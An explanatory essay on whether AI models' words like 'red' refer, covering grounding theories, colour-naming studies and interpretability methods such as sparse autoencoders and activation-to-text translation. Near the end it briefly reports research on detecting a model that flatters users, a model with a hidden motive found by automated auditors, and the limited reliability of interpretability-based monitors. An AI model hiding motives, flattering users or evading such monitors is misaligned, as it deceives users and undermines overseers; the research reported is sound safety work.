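They also consider CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for referential grounding, because its training rewards only correct matches. On their account, a network that has processed millions of pictures of red things might refer to nothing, while one that has only read about red things refers to red. This is hard to accept, because if a judge's opinion of a sentence can connect a model to tomatoes, a caption written by someone looking at a picture of a tomato should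 be able to do the same.

In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may represent things that don't correspond to any human concept. The networks that played colour-naming games may be an example. Because training rewarded them only for succeeding with each other, their "green" would refer to whatever colours they use it for, not to green.

### Selection by the world or by readers

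Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the theories Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on were made for animals and do not carry over to language models. A frog whose visual cells fire at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so selection among frogs depends directly on how their cells respond to the world. Training selects a language model for producing text that people approve of. Those people are connected to the world, but only their verdict on a piece of text reaches the model.

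Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A frog's cell is coupled to the fly, since it stops firing when the fly leaves. Red things are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but if every tomato turned blue overnight, the model would still describe tomatoes as red until someone gave it the new information.

Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers' use of words like "heavy" and "outside" changes with their surroundings, but the model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air. The same would apply to colour. Sunsets on Mars are blue around the sun, so the settlers would soon stop linking "sunset" with "red", but the model would keep doing so.

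The example shows that the model isn't tracking its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the model's words fail to refer. Its statement that the sunset is red is false because "red" still refers to red. A person who had never left Earth could make the same mistake and would also need correcting.

In Cojocariu's own view, reference begins with an organism's encounters with things. A child gets to know dogs, attaches the word "dog" to that experience and only then learns to use the word in general statements. Applied strictly, this would mean that people blind from birth cannot refer to red, since they have never seen it. But a blind person who asks for the red shirt is surely asking for the red one. Any plausible version of the view must therefore allow some words to get their reference through other words.

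Floridi and colleagues claim that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. People have already connected the words in the training text to the world, and the model uses those connections without making any of its own. For example, it learns that people say tomatoes are red without learning that they are red. In reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, they argue that even if some of a model's states track features of the world, they do so only through the connections people have made.

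Both sides agree that a model's connection to red things runs through human writers, but they disagree about whether an inherited connection counts. Floridi and colleagues say that adding cameras does not solve the problem, because a digital picture is itself a representation, and that robots process representations of sensor data instead of experiencing the world. But the human brain also works from signals, which come from cones in the eye. If processing signals rules out grounding, it seems to rule it out for people too, unless conscious experience makes the difference.

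### Harnad's demand for a body

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a response to Floridi and colleagues, Harnad argues that grounding requires the capacity to do things with what words refer to. To ground "red" directly, a learner must sort or choose things and learn from its mistakes. Harnad doesn't think this experience has to be conscious.

Harnad still holds that a learner with enough directly grounded words, perhaps as few as 1,000, can ground the rest through descriptions. He says language models have not grounded any. He calls their performance cheating, because they extract patterns from an enormous amount of text written by people whose words are grounded. But a model can help a person ground a new word, because its description only has to use words that are already grounded for that person.

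On Harnad's view, people blind from birth can understand "red" without seeing it. They cannot ground the word directly, but they can learn that it names the visible property that blood and ripe tomatoes share, because they have grounded "blood" and "tomato" by touch, taste and smell. A model may have the same description of red, but on this view it cannot understand the description because none of its words are grounded.

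Harnad, however, says that grounding needs sensory and motor abilities indistinguishable from a normal person's, which would exclude every existing robot. His account of category learning seems to need much less. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe recent robot models whose training combines images, language and actions, and rewards success at physical tasks. If such a robot learned by trial and error to put red blocks in one box and orange blocks in another, it would have done for "red" what Harnad describes, though not for the thousand or so words he thinks a language needs.

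### Two networks with the same weights

Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine Swamp LLM, a network whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. It would give the same answers about tomatoes as the trained model, but in their view its states would refer to nothing, because it has no history of training. The table applies the main accounts to this network, an ordinary text-only chatbot and a person blind from birth. The entries follow from the accounts, though their defenders do not discuss every case.

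| What gives "red" its meaning | Person blind from birth | Text-only chatbot | Chance copy of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its relations to other concepts | Yes, as far as they know them | Yes, as far as it has learned them | The same as the chatbot |
| The history of the word | Yes | Yes | No, unless it takes the word from a prompt |
| Selection for accuracy | Probably | Yes, after preference tuning | No |
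| Sensory and motor abilities | Yes, through descriptions | No | No |

The engineer would draw the same diagram for the chatbot and for the copy of it that arose by chance. If what "red" refers to depends on the word's history or on selection for accuracy, the diagram cannot show whether the chatbot's word "red" refers to the colour, even if the relations in the diagram closely match people's.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even a little further training could start to give the copy's states the right functions. If the copy already answers questions about colour correctly, training it for accuracy would hardly change its weights, and its answers would stay the same. Oddly, its "red" would still go from referring to nothing to referring to red.

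## What do sight and context add to text?

A chatbot trained only on text has learned "red" without the scenes in which people used the word. Someone who asks for "the blue one" is usually looking at the same things as the listener, and a transcript leaves those things out. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, calculate how much of a speaker's meaning goes missing with them. They start from an equation:

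H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which is everything else the speaker and listener share, including their earlier conversation. The left side is the listener's uncertainty about the meaning when she has only the words. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that remains once she also has the context, and the second is the uncertainty the context removes.

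If "the blue one" could mean any of eight equally likely shades, a listener needs three yes-or-no questions to identify the right one, so the words leave three bits of uncertainty. If the listener then sees three colour chips and only one is blue, the context supplies all three bits. If two of the chips are blue, the context supplies two bits and one bit of uncertainty remains.

Cheng and Cotterell prove a limit on how often anyone can recover the intended meaning from the words alone. The more uncertainty the words leave, relative to the number of possible meanings, the lower the limit. If there are eight possible shades and the words leave three bits of uncertainty, the limit is one in eight, the same as guessing. A larger model or more training text can't raise it, because a model's activations contain only the information about the speaker's choice that is already in the words.

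The limit can also be far too loose. Suppose there are 32 equally likely shades and four phrases, each covering a different eight. Hearing a phrase leaves three bits of uncertainty, and the best guess is right one time in eight, but the formula only rules out success rates above 59 per cent.

### Guessing a shade from its description

To test the limit on colour, Cheng and Cotterell used records of a game in which two people saw the same three chips and one described a chip for the other to pick. They kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked correctly, since the words and the chips together had been enough to identify the right one. They then gave the descriptions to six models with 2 to 14 billion weights, and trained a small network to predict the described chip's CIELAB coordinates from each model's activations. Three of the models had also learned from images, but all six received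 only the words in this test.

The researchers rescaled the coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the true colour. They put the ceiling at 70 per cent of rounds, and no model exceeded it.

That ceiling is an estimate from a classifier that read language models' activations, and a classifier that extracted more from the descriptions might have raised it. The proof for continuous colours also has a gap. It divides colour space into bins whose centres are at least twice the tolerance apart, and assumes that a guess within the tolerance of the true shade always lands in the same bin as that shade. This works only for shades at the centre of a bin. Suppose two centres are at 0.3 and 0.7 on a line, and the tolerance is 0.2. A shade at 0.49 belongs to the first bin, but a guess of 0.52 lands in the second, even though it is only 0.03 away.

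The proof for a fixed list of meanings does not have this problem. Cheng and Cotterell tested that version on Mandarin television subtitles, where speakers often drop a pronoun that is obvious from the situation. The models had to identify the intended pronoun from 12 options. A simple rule was right 85 per cent of the time by copying the pronoun if there was one and guessing "I" otherwise. The models did little better, and the ceiling on accuracy was about 93 per cent.

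These limits also apply to human listeners. An English speaker in the octopus's place on the cable could not tell which shade of blue an islander had in mind. The result also does not show that models lack the conventional meaning of "blue", since a model could identify exactly which shades people call blue and still be unable to tell which one this speaker meant. A reader can also get some of the missing context from text, such as an earlier message describing the other two chips as yellow and grey.

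### What ratings of words can measure

Training on images might also change what a model learns about words in general. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images. Seven of the rated features, such as pleasantness and concreteness, do not refer to a particular sense. The others measure how strongly people experience the thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of each of five parts of the body.

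The table gives the number of features for which the team found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The decline was less regular when the team compared similarity matrices of the words. For OpenAI's two models, the average correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but 0.21 lower for motor features. For Google's two models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor features, which did not differ significantly from each other.

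GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the features that people's ratings tie closely to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. How closely a feature was tied to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across features, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images was responsible, but the models in each pair differed in other ways that the companies have not disclosed. Xu's team also found that the text-only DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), three models that could process images did no better than the others on the same visual ratings. The case that images improve these ratings is therefore fairly weak.

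The ratings also contain little information about colour. They record how much people experience a thing by seeing it, on a scale from 0 to 5. A tomato and a cucumber could both score 5, so a model could match people's ratings perfectly without any information about which is red and which is green. When the team first gave the models the sensory and motor questions, the responses were that a model has no body and cannot experience anything. The team then asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, which turned the task into predicting what people would say. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trains models directly on such ratings, which can bring their answers closer to people's without giving them any sensory input.

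In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) show that language models' agreement with people depends heavily on how the question is asked. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models rated nouns on 14 scales, one of them for colour, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.87 set by the consistency of the human ratings. The researchers also asked the models what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", sorted the answers into kinds, and compared how often models and people gave each kind for each word. On this task, no model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.38, though two groups of people would correlate at above 0.9. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other inner states.

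A model can therefore classify a word as related to emotion but not use that connection when describing the word freely. Some of the difference between models and people may come from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, because models without it were moderately closer to people. The main comparison also used only abstract words, so the difference may be smaller for words like "tomato" or "red".

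### How a network links a word to a scene

Ratings and lists show only a model's output. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that connect a word to the scene around it. They trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. Each word had one code number in the notes and an unrelated one in speech, so the networks had to learn the connection between "book" in a note about a child holding one and "book" in a spoken sentence.

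The test used 100 common nouns. A network read a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this", and the team measured how probable it made the spoken word "book". They then replaced the book in the note with a toy or another object and measured again. The benefit of the matching scene is the average of

log [P(word | matching scene) / P(word | other scene)]

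If "book" has a probability of 3 per cent after the matching note and 1 per cent after another, the benefit is log 3, or 1.10. Early in training, the benefit was greatest for words whose two forms had often occurred near each other. Later the benefit kept growing but was less closely linked to how often the forms had occurred near each other, so the networks had probably learned more than which pairs go together.

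The model made the connection through attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from some earlier positions to the current one. Certain heads in the middle layers, which Wu and colleagues call aggregate heads, copied information from "book" in the note to the position just before the spoken word. An older type of network, which has no attention heads and compresses everything it has read into a running summary, hardly benefited from the matching scene.

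The team tested whether the aggregate heads mattered by switching them off and comparing the effect with that of switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random. They repeated the experiment with photographs in place of the notes, using DINOv2, the image model trained without captions, to turn the photographs into input. The table shows the fully trained networks' surprisal for the right word, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they assigned to it.

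| Scene | Heads switched off (average) | All heads on | Random heads off | Aggregate heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | 7 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photographs | 13 | 7.69 | 7.87 | 8.40 |

Switching off the aggregate heads roughly halved the typical probability of the right word in both versions. The networks therefore use this information, which a probe could not have shown.

Whether this counts as grounding depends on the experiment. In the first, the notes are words, so the network connects one set of symbols to another, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In the second, they used an image generator to paint over the object in a photograph, and the network then gave the word for that object a lower probability. The network's choice of word therefore depends on what is present, at least in a picture. Cojocariu criticised text-only models for lacking this kind of connection.

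None of the test words named a colour. Wu and colleagues found many heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-size vision-language model, but did not switch them off, so it is not yet clear how much such a model relies on them.

### How vision-language models name colours

Vision-language models can name colours from images, and for typical colours their names are close to people's. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed Munsell chips to six models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models gave the human name for 83 to 100 per cent of the 111 chips that people name most consistently. On all 330 chips, agreement was 64 to 83 per cent. For the full set, the standard was two computer models of human naming, so errors in those models may explain some of the disagreement.

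The team then showed the models 957 colour samples and asked for a name in everyday language, 100 times per sample. The models had 21 terms in common, which made up about two-thirds of all answers. These were Berlin and Kay's 11 basic terms and ten others, such as "teal", "peach" and "maroon".

Beyond these, the models differed widely. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM-V-4.5 used the shared terms for over 88 per cent of their answers, and GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue". About half of Qwen2.5's answers used other terms, mostly formed by adding a word such as "light" or "dark". Qwen2.5 was also much less consistent than GLM4.1V, which had 24 names that it gave to at least one sample all 100 times, while Qwen2.5 had two. Gomez-Villa and colleagues contrast GLM4.1V with people, who they say have a separate name for each of those blues. But the samples came from a survey that pooled many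 people's vocabularies, and one person might well call most of them "blue" too.

The shared vocabulary was much smaller in most other languages, with 22 terms in Chinese but only six in French, Japanese and Korean. The team attributes this to a lack of training data. The count also excludes any word that even one model didn't use. The French list leaves out "vert" (green), although green was the colour the models named most often in French.

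Models also name a colour differently depending on the object it is on. The team rendered objects such as mugs, sofas and cubes in all 957 colours used for the plain samples. Qwen2.5 used the shared terms in 55 per cent of its answers for plain samples and 90 per cent for objects. Another model, InternVL3, added a word like "light" or "dark" in about 54 per cent of its answers for sofas but 6 per cent for cubes.

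The part of the model that handles language affects some of these choices, but the effect does not consistently rise or fall with that part's size. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four versions of InternVL that had the same image-processing network but language models of different sizes. The shared terms made up 73 per cent of answers with the smallest language model (1 billion weights), 60 per cent with 8 billion and 79 per cent with 14 billion. "Brown" fell from 10 per cent of answers with the smallest to 3 per cent with the 8-billion version. The team did not test one language model with several image networks, so the results cannot show which part matters more.

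People's colour associations also depend on language and culture. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) asked 325 people to match words to the 480 colours on a game board, and gave the same task to 162 models of the same type as CLIP. The models' answers were close to people's for foods and plants, but they did badly on abstract words and popular culture, where they often defaulted to blue. Most of the participants spoke Spanish, and they overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor" because of a popular song about a yellow one. Real tractors are more often red or green, so a model that learned the colour from photographs of them would not match the participants' choice.

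Newer models judge colours better. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) tested how well models could rank colour differences by size. GPT-5.4 was right 92 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88 per cent, and four versions of Qwen 75 to 79 per cent. The first three models could also estimate the colour of the light in a scene, while the Qwen models gave roughly the same daylight value whatever the light was. But on a related task, Claude Opus 4.7 did much better with words than with pictures. It correctly named the direction of a photograph's colour cast (the tint that lighting gives it) every time, but chose the properly corrected photograph only 67 per cent of the time.

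## If every weight of a network is known, is the meaning of its parts known?

Engineers can copy every weight of an artificial network exactly. If a complete copy still doesn't show what a unit means, missing connections can't be the reason, though they might be with a map of a brain.

### One unit, three meanings

The unit described earlier subtracts one input from another. Suppose it also passes on negative results, so that its activation is x₁ − x₂. The table shows three ways to connect it.

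| Source of x₁ | Source of x₂ | Activation | What a positive activation signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| L cone at 0.8 | M cone at 0.3 | +0.5 | Roughly reddish light |
| M cone at 0.3 | L cone at 0.8 | −0.5 | Roughly greenish light |
| Left ear at 0.8 | Right ear at 0.3 | +0.5 | A sound to the left |

The weights are +1 and −1 in every row. The first two rows describe the same light, and the activation changes sign only because the inputs are swapped. An engineer who sees only the weights can tell that the unit subtracts one input from the other, but not whether +0.5 means red, green or left.

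The rest of a trained network may give her some clues. L and M cones respond similarly to most lights, while S cones respond quite differently, and training on natural scenes could leave traces of this pattern in the weights. But she can use these traces only if she already knows how cones respond to natural scenes, just as she needed people's similarity ratings to match her code numbers to colours.

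### Where does the wiring end?

If sensors such as cones and ears count as part of the wiring, a diagram that included them would distinguish all three rows of the table, but it would contain more than connections. A cell is an L cone because of its pigment, and the engineer would need chemistry to learn which light that pigment absorbs. Tinted glasses would also change which objects the unit responds to without changing anything in the eye. To account for that, the diagram would have to include the glasses, then the lamp and the tomato, and it would no longer be a diagram of the network alone.

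A unit's outputs can also help an engineer work out what it represents. If a positive activation turns a robot's head to the left, the unit is more likely to represent sounds than colours, but the engineer has to know that the output goes to a motor in the neck. A text-only chatbot has no equivalent of a cone cell in the eye or a motor. Its inputs and outputs are code numbers, and a separate table pairs each number with a piece of text. If the engineer adds that table to the diagram, she still has to read English to understand that 2266 stands for "red".

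A wiring diagram that includes the sensors and their physical properties can show what a unit responds to. It may still not show what the unit represents, since a cell that compares signals from L and M cones responds to ripe fruit, blushing faces and traffic lights.

### Different wiring, same concepts

Networks with different wiring can also do the same job. Suppose two units each replace negative results with zero, and a third subtracts the second unit's activation from the first's:

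max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁) = x₁ − x₂

For inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 this gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and for 0.3 and 0.8 it gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The three units together compute exactly what the single unit did. If meaning required one particular pattern of connections, no two people could share a concept, because no two brains have the same synapses.

In the 1980s, Paul Churchland developed a version of the conceptual-role view, called state-space semantics, that allows for such differences. He proposed that a concept is a position in a space of activations with one dimension per unit, and that its meaning depends on where it lies relative to other concepts.

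Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions in different spaces cannot be compared. Red has three coordinates in a network with three units and ten in a network with ten, so it makes no sense to ask whether red is in the same place in both. Networks of equal size are no easier to compare, because the first unit in one may have a different function from the first unit in the other. Churchland could say that two dimensions match if they respond to the same feature of the world, such as brightness. But then the link to the world would determine what the dimensions mean, and he would have to explain that link.

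Distances between concepts can be compared even when their coordinates cannot. The table gives made-up activations for two networks of different sizes.

| | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.9) |
| Orange | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.7) |
| Green | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) |
| Distance from red to orange | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Distance from red to green | 1.13 | 1.10 |
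| Distance from orange to green | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.99, though three distances are too few to prove anything.

In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell applied this method to networks they had trained to sort colour samples into five categories. The networks received measurements of the light each sample reflected, in one of four codings. One coding used 12 numbers per sample, and another wrote the same numbers as 96 binary digits. Each network had three hidden units between its input and output. Laakso and Cottrell measured the distances between the samples' activations in this hidden layer and found that networks with different codings arranged the colours similarly. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and again found similar arrangements. Neuroscientists later called this kind of comparison representational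 similarity analysis.

Laakso and Cottrell showed that networks with different dimensions can be compared, but part of the objection still applies. They knew which activation was a network's response to a red sample because they had shown it that sample, not because of the distances between activations. All the networks had also learned from the same category labels, which makes activations for samples with the same label more similar, whatever the wiring.

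Fodor and Lepore also thought that a theory of meaning has to specify when two concepts are the same, and that a correlation only measures how similar they are. Churchland thought similarity was enough. The surveys of colour naming support him on this point, since speakers of the same language disagree about where red ends and still understand one another.

### Reading the weights alone

Laakso and Cottrell had to run their networks on colour samples to get activations. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that a language model could interpret a small network without running it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that played a simple computer game and asked which game it was. Astra correctly identified the game, without using tools, as Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks.

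In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on four game networks, using Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models identified the right game in all 12 attempts. Their accuracy fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights, so the prompt alone could not explain their correct answers.

But the prompt supplied much of the meaning. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the prompt labelled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each input came from one cell of the game's grid. The size of the weights from each cell therefore gives a map of which cells the network weights most heavily for each kind of object. In Breakout, the large "agent" weights lie in a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. When Goworek's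 team designed three new games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the games worked, and often named a familiar game instead.

Weights can reveal what a network computes even without labels. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate a Breakout network into ordinary code without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. When the team repeated this without telling the models anything about the game, the new programs still reproduced the network's outputs, and Opus 5.5 recognised the ball and the paddle. This network was unusually easy to read because Astra had written its weights to carry out a simple plan, and only 815 of the 20,486 were nonzero. Recognising a ball and a paddle also requires prior knowledge of games.

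*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to exchanging the two cones. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without the class names. Some had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset whose ten classes have a standard order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Opus 5.5 named the dataset and found this division in the weights.

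Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy at 82 per cent. Opus 5.5 still found that those four outputs belonged together, but every interpretation it gave of a pair of classes was wrong. Output 2 now stood for aeroplanes, whereas in the standard order it stands for birds. Opus 5.5 found the grouping in the weights but evidently took the names from what it had learned about CIFAR-10. It also described a network trained on satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs.

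Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and the failure of one model does not show that the weights lack the information. Someone who could run the network could search for the picture that activates output 2 most strongly, and might get something with wings against a blue sky. This search needs no pictures from the original collection, but it does require knowing that the inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels in a grid, which Ahmed's prompt stated. If someone exchanged the names "red" and "green", the same search would produce red grass.

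Some facts about a network don't depend on such labels. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra identified which attention heads copy earlier text in three small language models, and that its answers matched the measured ones exactly. Given only the weights of two models, Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the one that flattered its users. Unlike copying, which is a pattern of connections, flattery depends on what the words mean, though the second task may also have been harder.

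### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study large language models mostly work with activations. They would like to give each unit a meaning, but many units seem to have several unrelated jobs. One unit in an image model became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations. For example, two units can hold three concepts:

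| Concept | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| France | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later unit multiplies the two activations by that concept's numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only red is present, the check for red gives 1 and the other two give 0. If red and music are both present, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for red and music each give only about 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together, and neither unit has a meaning of its own.

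A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It takes a list of activations, h, converts it into a much longer list of "features", f, and tries to rebuild the original list from them:

f = max(0, Ah + b)

ĥ = Bf + c

A and B are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ĥ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts all four to make this quantity small:

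‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second adds up the features and multiplies the total by λ, which penalizes using many at once. In the example, an ideal autoencoder would find three features, and the columns of B would be the rows of the table.

The model's weights determine which activations a given text produces. But researchers choose the texts, and A and B belong to the autoencoder, not to the model. An autoencoder trained on texts that never mention colour would probably have no feature for red.

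The features also come without names. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, and if these include "scarlet", "crimson" and "ripe tomato", they label it "red". An autoencoder can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write and score the labels. The label depends on the inputs and on a reader who knows what the words mean. If each word were replaced by a code number, the engineer would learn only that a certain feature responds to 2266.

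A convincing label for part of a network can also be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

Researchers now disagree about how common superposition is. Cammarata, who helped to find the early evidence for it, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread that evidence. In Cammarata's view, a unit usually acquires related functions during training. For example, one unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (apparently a unit's positive and negative activations,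 counted separately) have one main function. The figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as one function. If it is right, researchers may not need autoencoders to find the parts of a network, but they will still need examples to work out what those parts respond to.

### Changing a feature

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature, as Bhalla and colleagues did with a model's surface of colours. One can add a multiple of the feature's column of B to the activations, or subtract its contribution. If strengthening the "red" feature makes the model write "red" where it would have written "blue", the feature affects which word the model chooses.

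The model's weights determine how much such a change matters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. The experiment still needs a prompt, which comes from outside the weights, and someone has to know what the output words mean. If the engineer found that strengthening a feature makes her network output 2266, she would learn what the feature does inside the network but not which colour it concerns.

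### Translating activations into text

A newer approach turns activations into words automatically. One such method is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe and improve in *Circuits Updates*. It uses a table of how much later numbers in the model would change if each activation changed slightly. This table depends on the input as well as the weights, so the method averages it over many positions in a collection of texts.

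Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

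Accurate rebuilding does not guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings. If the first copy wrote "green" wherever it now writes "red", and the second copy learned to reverse the swap, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this measure does not require the descriptions to be readable or to relate to what the activation represents. To keep the descriptions in ordinary English, they start both copies with the model's knowledge of English, train them first on summaries of real texts, and penalise drift into a private code. They found little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse.

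The descriptions can also predict what a model will do. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the line ending in that word. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

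But the descriptions often contain false details, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about particular names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain those words. A description that mentions white is therefore weak evidence that a model is representing white, unless other tests agree. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that some errors come from the describing model's priors about what texts contain. Such errors resemble Opus 5.5's mistakes about CIFAR-10.

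One model's descriptions of another model's activations can contain some information from the activations themselves. A common objection is that the describing model may only be guessing the text that the other model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three models with different secret words received the same text, but the descriptions of their activations differed, which the text alone cannot explain.

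Such descriptions can be useful even when they are unreliable. Anthropic had automated auditors investigate a model with a hidden motive. The auditors identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they had the descriptions, and in less than 3 per cent when they did not, even with other tools.

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining networks by breaking them into understandable components. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve, and that translating activations into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier,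 according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

The difficulty of a full explanation was only part of the reason for Anthropic's change. Lindsey also says newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need ways to inspect activations now. The decision therefore does not show that a full explanation is impossible.

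## What has brain wiring explained about colour?

The best example of wiring explaining a colour signal comes from the fruit fly. In *Hue selectivity from recurrent circuitry in Drosophila*, Christenson, Sanz Diez and colleagues (2024) found that some cells in the fly's optic lobe, which processes vision, respond to narrow ranges of hue. They then used a connectome to work out how the circuit makes those cells selective.

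### From light to hue

The fly has four types of colour receptor. *Color vision in insects* (Schnaitmann, Pagni and Reiff, 2020) gives their peak sensitivities as 345 and 375 nanometres (both ultraviolet), 437 (blue) and 508 (green). As in the human eye, information about colour comes from comparing the receptors' responses. In the fly, this comparison starts at the endings of the receptors' own fibres, which inhibit one another. For example, blue light excites the ending of a blue receptor, while ultraviolet and longer wavelengths inhibit it.

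These opponent signals pass to cells called Tm5a, Tm5b, Tm5c and Tm20. Christenson and colleagues recorded the cells' activity while flies looked at mixtures of light from six lamps. They described each mixture by how much light each receptor type would absorb. If the total absorbed is fixed, the mixtures fill a three-dimensional space with white at the centre. A mixture's hue is its direction from white, and its saturation is its distance from white.

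A cell that only adds and subtracts its inputs has a response proportional to s × cos θ, where s is the saturation and θ is the angle between the light's hue and the cell's preferred hue. The team measured departures from this rule with two numbers, κ and α. A formula that behaves as they describe is

response = s^α × (e^(κ cos θ) − 1) / (e^κ − 1)

This becomes s × cos θ when α is 1 and κ is close to 0. A higher κ narrows the range of hues that produce a strong response. At 60 degrees from the preferred hue, the response is half the maximum when κ is close to 0, but only 18 per cent of it when κ is 3. A lower α makes saturation matter less. Halving the saturation halves the response when α is 1 but reduces it by only 16 per cent when α is 0.25.

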